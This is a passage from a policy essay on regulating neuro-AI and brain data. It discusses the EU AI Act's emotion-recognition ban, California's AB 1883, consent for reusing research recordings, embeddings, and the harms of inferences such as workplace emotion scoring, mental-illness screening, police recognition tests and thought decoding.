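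The European Group on Ethics, which gives the European Commission independent advice, published its neuro-AI statement on 8 September 2026. The group argues in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim. It wants regulators to look at "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that together collect and reuse brain data. It acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and asks for rules proportionate to both current and plausible future capabilities.

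ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's five recommendations without mentioning a ban on any specific inference. The recommendations include protecting inferences drawn from neural data under EU data protection law, shielding people from disproportionate control when others use such inferences in consequential decisions, and checking whether existing EU rules fit these systems.

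Farahany and colleagues propose a different kind of rule, a fiduciary duty like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would require makers of brain-computer interfaces to act in their users' best interests, which would cover even harms that a list of restricted inferences had not anticipated. But the duty would bind only companies that have users, so it would not apply to a police force or an insurer that bought the recordings.

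### Restricting particular uses

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to EEG headbands much as it does to cameras, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, which includes physiological characteristics. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that emotion recognition has limited reliability and generalises poorly, and that workers and pupils have little power to object.

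The preamble separates emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an employer may still use a system that detects when a pilot or driver is tired. It doesn't list attention among the emotions, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, using emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention is prohibited. The guidelines also don't count general monitoring for stress or burnout as a medical or safety use. Courts aren't bound by the guidelines and have yet to settle these questions.

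Rules that list restricted uses can be clear and quick to enforce, but the lists have gaps. Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition, though it treats it as high-risk and requires users of such systems to tell people about them. A shop or a dating service could therefore try to infer a customer's emotions. The Act also doesn't stop a company from collecting recordings for a use that lawmakers haven't thought of yet.

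California's AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states or that collect neural data. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law applies to private companies, every level of state government and labour contractors (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026). Its exemption for aircraft, military and space work covers only surveillance reasonably necessary to comply with federal rules or contracts.

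The legislature narrowed the bill as it progressed. The version summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) also barred inferences from a worker's gait or about legally protected activities such as union organising, but the final ban covers neither. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, records in its *Bill Tracker* that the Senate's appropriations committee also removed workers' right to sue. That leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. An employer that monitors 1,000 workers could owe up to $500,000 if each worker counts as a violation, but no more than $500 if the whole programme counts as one.

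Limiting the ban to tools that use AI may also leave a gap. On one drowsiness benchmark, a linear regression on brain rhythms performed nearly as well as a foundation model, and workers would be no better off being judged by the simpler program. California defines AI broadly, so its courts may count a fitted regression as AI, but a fixed formula that divides one rhythm by another might fall outside the ban.

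### What broad rules could cost research

Many brain researchers worry less about loopholes than about rules that restrict too much. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, who favour strong protection, cite a warning from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that current legal frameworks may block the ethical reuse of consumer recordings in medical research. If every new use needed fresh consent, nobody could have assembled an archive like REVE's from 92 datasets. Some of its recordings come from patients who had suffered cardiac arrest, many of whom will have died since.

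Open data also makes false claims easier to catch. Because the reading dataset was public, researchers were able to find that EEG-to-text models did as well on noise as on real recordings, and others re-examined the 90% stress score on recordings from the same classroom. If a law meant to protect mental privacy restricted access to public archives but not private ones, Sabi and Hemispheric could keep training on their own recordings, but outsiders would lack the data to test models like theirs. False claims about mind reading would then be harder to refute.

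This is a good argument against requiring consent for each project, but a weaker one against the current laws. The US state privacy laws largely exempt research that already follows human-subjects rules, and EU law generally treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of the data collection, if safeguards are in place. Deciding who counts as a researcher is difficult. A startup training a commercial model on a hospital archive may describe its work as scientific research, sometimes correctly.

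Szoszkiewicz and Yuste prefer what they call data solidarity, in which contributors' recordings would be a shared resource, high-value research would receive public support, and contributors would share in the benefits. Researchers are also drafting voluntary rules. The International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* describes a governance toolkit whose first draft was due to go to the initiative's ethics group for review in September 2026. Voluntary rules can guide a university's ethics committee, but they can't restrain a company that doesn't adopt them.

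### Recordings reused for purposes nobody named

Informed consent is harder to get for foundation models than for earlier software, because developers collect the recordings before other people choose the uses. The developer of a seizure detector could tell patients what it was for.

Hanley and colleagues give the example of the Temple University Hospital archive, which contains seizure recordings collected from more than 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. Several leading brain foundation models were trained on it. A patient who had an EEG after a seizure couldn't have agreed to help build a model that someone might later adapt to infer moods, because no such model existed. Hospitals removed names and shared the data with researchers in good faith, and each later step may also have been lawful, even though nobody asked the patient about the result.

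Companies can repurpose their own data in the same way. Hanley and colleagues expect foundation models to let a sleep headband company develop features for mood or focus at a fraction of the previous cost. A customer who agreed to sleep tracking might find that, after an update, the company uses three years of stored sleep recordings to infer their past moods. Asking for consent again before each new kind of inference would be a modest burden for a company that already has the customer's email address.

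Asking for consent again wouldn't solve the larger problem, because the people whose recordings train a model are mostly not the people it puts at risk. Tai's test of whether someone's recording had helped to train a classifier ranged from useless to weak, so being in a training archive seems to expose a person only slightly. A worker whose employer runs the finished model on their EEG is much more exposed, whether or not they contributed a recording. If one patient refuses to contribute, an archive like REVE's loses one of 24,274 people, which doesn't protect the worker. Protecting workers requires rules about what employers may do, though consent at the hospital still respects patients' wishes about their own data.

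Hanley and colleagues likewise suggest moving from ownership and copyright, which dominate arguments about training data for language models, to stewardship and collective governance. In practice, a hospital could release recordings only to developers who accept limits on what the model may infer. Those limits would also have to bind anyone who downloads the model's weights, since they could train a new classifier on top. Deleting a patient's recording after training does not change the weights.

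#### Embeddings

Definitions written for raw data may not cover embeddings. A company could argue that measuring the nervous system produced the recording but not the embedding computed from it. A regulator could reply that the embedding depends on the measurement and preserves much of its content. California's definition excludes information inferred from nonneural data, which suggests that information inferred from neural data might count, though a court might read it differently.

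A company has a better chance of avoiding data protection rules by arguing that its embeddings are anonymous, but whether they are depends on who holds them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to names but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. By the same reasoning, embeddings could be anonymous for a laboratory with no reference set but not for a headset company with customer accounts.

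A workable test would therefore depend on what the holder could do with the embeddings. If a simple classifier could use them to identify individuals or infer a protected state, the law should treat the embeddings as it treats the recording. The company should have to run that test with several kinds of attack.

### When accuracy makes an inference worse

People often assume that a method has to work before it needs restricting. That would be true if the only harm came from exposing real secrets, but false inferences hurt people too. Suppose an inference about someone is right with probability p. The harm it does to an average person is

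expected harm = p × harm if correct + (1 − p) × harm if false

As inferences become more accurate, the harm comes less from wrong answers and more from correct ones. Greater accuracy is an improvement when a correct inference helps the person, as when a headband detects that a driver is falling asleep. It doesn't solve the problem when a correct inference hurts them, as when an employer learns that an applicant has depression. A ban on an unreliable inference should therefore end when good evidence shows that the inference has become reliable, unless a correct answer would also cause harm.

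The harm of a false inference depends on whether anyone acts on it. Horoscopes are usually harmless because few employers consult them. EEG scores can seem credible because they come from a scientific instrument, and an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma partly based on one. The committee that analysed AB 1883 for the California Assembly called the practices the bill targeted "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". A method can be both, since it can intrude on everyone it measures even if it is wrong about most of them.

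The table applies this to the inferences that people most often propose to restrict.

| Inference | Reliability now | If correct | If false | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion or attention, at work or school | Poor | Exposes feelings to someone with power over the person | Undeserved discipline | Rarely without a cost |
| Mental illness, for hiring or insurance | Unproven beyond small datasets | Lost job or higher premium | The same, for a healthy person | Only by giving up the job or policy |
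| Recognition of crime details, by police | Good with cooperative volunteers, poor against tricks | Suspect supplies evidence against themselves | Wrongful conviction | Partly, by refusing or using tricks |
| Links between recordings in different databases | Good in groups of dozens, unknown for a city | Exposes medical or personal history | Someone else's history attached to the person | No, once the recordings exist |
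| Unspoken words | Near chance from outside the skull, partial with implants | Exposes private thoughts | Invented words attributed to the person | Mostly, for now |

#### Emotion and attention at work or school

The case for a ban is strongest for inferring emotion and attention at work and in school, because it holds whether or not the technology improves. EEG models can barely detect how viewers rate their own feelings, and there is no agreed marker of attention in a classroom. Even a correct reading would reveal to a manager which workers resent a new policy, or to a teacher which child is unhappy at home, when neither the workers nor the child chose to say so. Workers and pupils can rarely refuse without consequences.

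Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that software rates how empathetic Nicolle Pillion sounds when she answers patients' phone calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, and that her hoarse voice has caused her problems with it. An unusual alpha rhythm could likewise wrongly lower the score of an employee wearing an EEG headband. The employee would have even less idea why, because people can hear a hoarse voice but can't see an alpha rhythm.

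Drowsiness detection deserves separate treatment because the evidence for it is better and a correct warning may save the worker's life. But the harm from a false alarm depends on how the employer responds. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) describes a Chinese power company that has reportedly sent employees home or removed them from critical posts after warnings from sensors in their hats. A reasonable rule would allow drowsiness detection in dangerous jobs if the warning goes to the worker first and the scores never affect pay, promotion or discipline.

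The EU's rules leave room for that, but California's may not. In August the Lost Coast Outpost article described AB 1883 as allowing employers to collect brain data for safety. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), a law firm, says the bill allows safety uses only for tools outside the ban, and that the ban covers an AI headband that collects neural data. On that reading, a Californian mine could use a camera to detect a driver's sleepiness from drooping eyelids, but not a headband to detect it from EEG. This distinction would be hard to defend unless the headband's stored recordings carry a greater risk than the video, and a requirement to delete them after each shift would remove most of that risk.

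#### Mental illness, for hiring or insurance

A test that is useless for judging an individual can still be profitable. Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 customers, 50 of whom have depression, with a headset that is right 60% of the time for both ill and healthy people. It flags 30 of the ill customers and 380 of the healthy ones. About 7.3% of the flagged customers are ill, compared with 3.4% of the rest. If each ill customer costs the insurer $10,000 a year, it should expect to pay about $730 a year per flagged customer and $340 per unflagged customer.

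The insurer can therefore make money by charging flagged customers more, even though 380 of the 410 are well. The insurer's errors average out across the whole group, but a customer who is wrongly flagged still pays more. Competition won't eliminate a test like this, and may reward insurers that use it. Employers have a similar incentive if they have many applicants and lose nothing by turning a good one away.

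Customers know whether they smoke and can dispute a mistake, but few could dispute a depression score computed from their alpha rhythm. Insurers would answer that age and smoking, which they already use to set prices, are also imperfect guides, and that ignoring useful information makes low-risk customers pay for others. But if insurers could obtain scores computed from EEGs, people might avoid medical EEGs or refuse to contribute recordings to research, which would harm patients and science.

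US disability law already covers part of this. It generally bars employers from giving medical examinations before a job offer, and a test meant to reveal depression would normally count as one. A vendor could try to avoid the rule by selling a "resilience" or "cognitive fit" score. The restriction should therefore depend on what a score predicts or stands in for, not on its name. It should also cover scores bought from other companies, since people can't refuse a score they never hear about.

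Clinical use is different, because a doctor can follow a positive result with an interview and the patient gains from a correct diagnosis. If Hemispheric's test works, it should be used in clinics, but a company that runs such a test shouldn't be able to pass the result to an employer.

#### Recognition tests by police

Recognition tests detect a real effect, but a guilty suspect can disrupt them and an innocent one can fail them. False positives are a bigger problem when police screen a group. Suppose they test 20 people, one of whom is guilty, with a test that detects 80% of guilty people and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones. On average it would flag 0.8 guilty people and 1.9 innocent ones, so about 70% of those flagged would be innocent.

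A more accurate test would reduce these errors but strengthen another objection. Many legal systems let suspects stay silent, and a test that detects recognition in a silent person bypasses that right. Supporters can compare it to a blood sample, which courts may order as physical evidence, but the comparison is imperfect because the test measures blood flow or voltages in the head only to find out what the person knows. India already requires consent for such tests. The EU's AI Act classifies police polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk but does not ban them.

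Either ground justifies a ban on compulsory tests. Voluntary tests are a harder case, because an innocent suspect may want to take one. If courts accept good results, refusing will look like guilt, so consent in a police station will seldom be free. Courts could exclude all results until someone has measured error rates in real cases, and exclude any mention of a refusal as well.

#### Linking recordings across databases

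Unlike the other inferences, linking recordings from the same person already works in groups of dozens of people, even across sessions. Most of the harm comes from correct matches. Someone who took part anonymously in a study of drug use could be identified if their recording matched one in a headset company's customer files. They couldn't withdraw their brain pattern or change it as they would a stolen password. False matches would also do harm by attaching one person's diagnosis to another.

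Bans on re-identifying people from shared recordings and on matching customers' recordings against outside archives would fit this risk. Colorado's law, which is too narrow for mood scores, applies most naturally here because it concerns identification. The bans would be hard to enforce because anyone can run a match in private, so archives would still need agreements that make users identifiable and let the archive end their access.

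The ban would need exceptions for research that depends on matching. Security researchers have to attack anonymised data to find out whether the protection works, and developers need to detect when the same patient appears in both training and test data. Neither group needs to learn anyone's name, so the law could let them match recordings for these purposes but forbid them to attach a name or pass on the links.

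#### Unspoken words

Nobody has shown that a device outside the skull can recover the words of a private thought. The Lost Coast Outpost article suggests that managers might one day use decoded words or images to gain an advantage in salary negotiations, but current evidence doesn't show that they could do so now. The more immediate risk is that someone mistakes a product's fluent text for a transcript of thought. An employer who read "I hate this company" in a decoder's output might never ask how much of the sentence came from the language model.

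A ban on decoding people's unspoken words without their consent would burden almost no one today, because no legitimate business depends on it, and it would be harder to pass once one did. The main objection is that banning a capability suggests it exists, which helps companies that advertise it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by banning attempts and claimed results as well as successful decoding. In the meantime, regulators could ask companies like Sabi for evidence under ordinary rules against deceptive advertising, which would protect buyers without assuming the products work.

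Implants need a different rule, because decoding imagined speech could become the easiest way for some paralysed people to talk, and a ban would deny them that option. The rule should let the user control when decoding starts and what leaves the device, and stop the manufacturer from decoding or storing anything else. Kunz and colleagues have shown that a decoder can ignore inner speech or wait for an imagined keyword. A regulator could require one of these safeguards by default and forbid the manufacturer from switching it off remotely.
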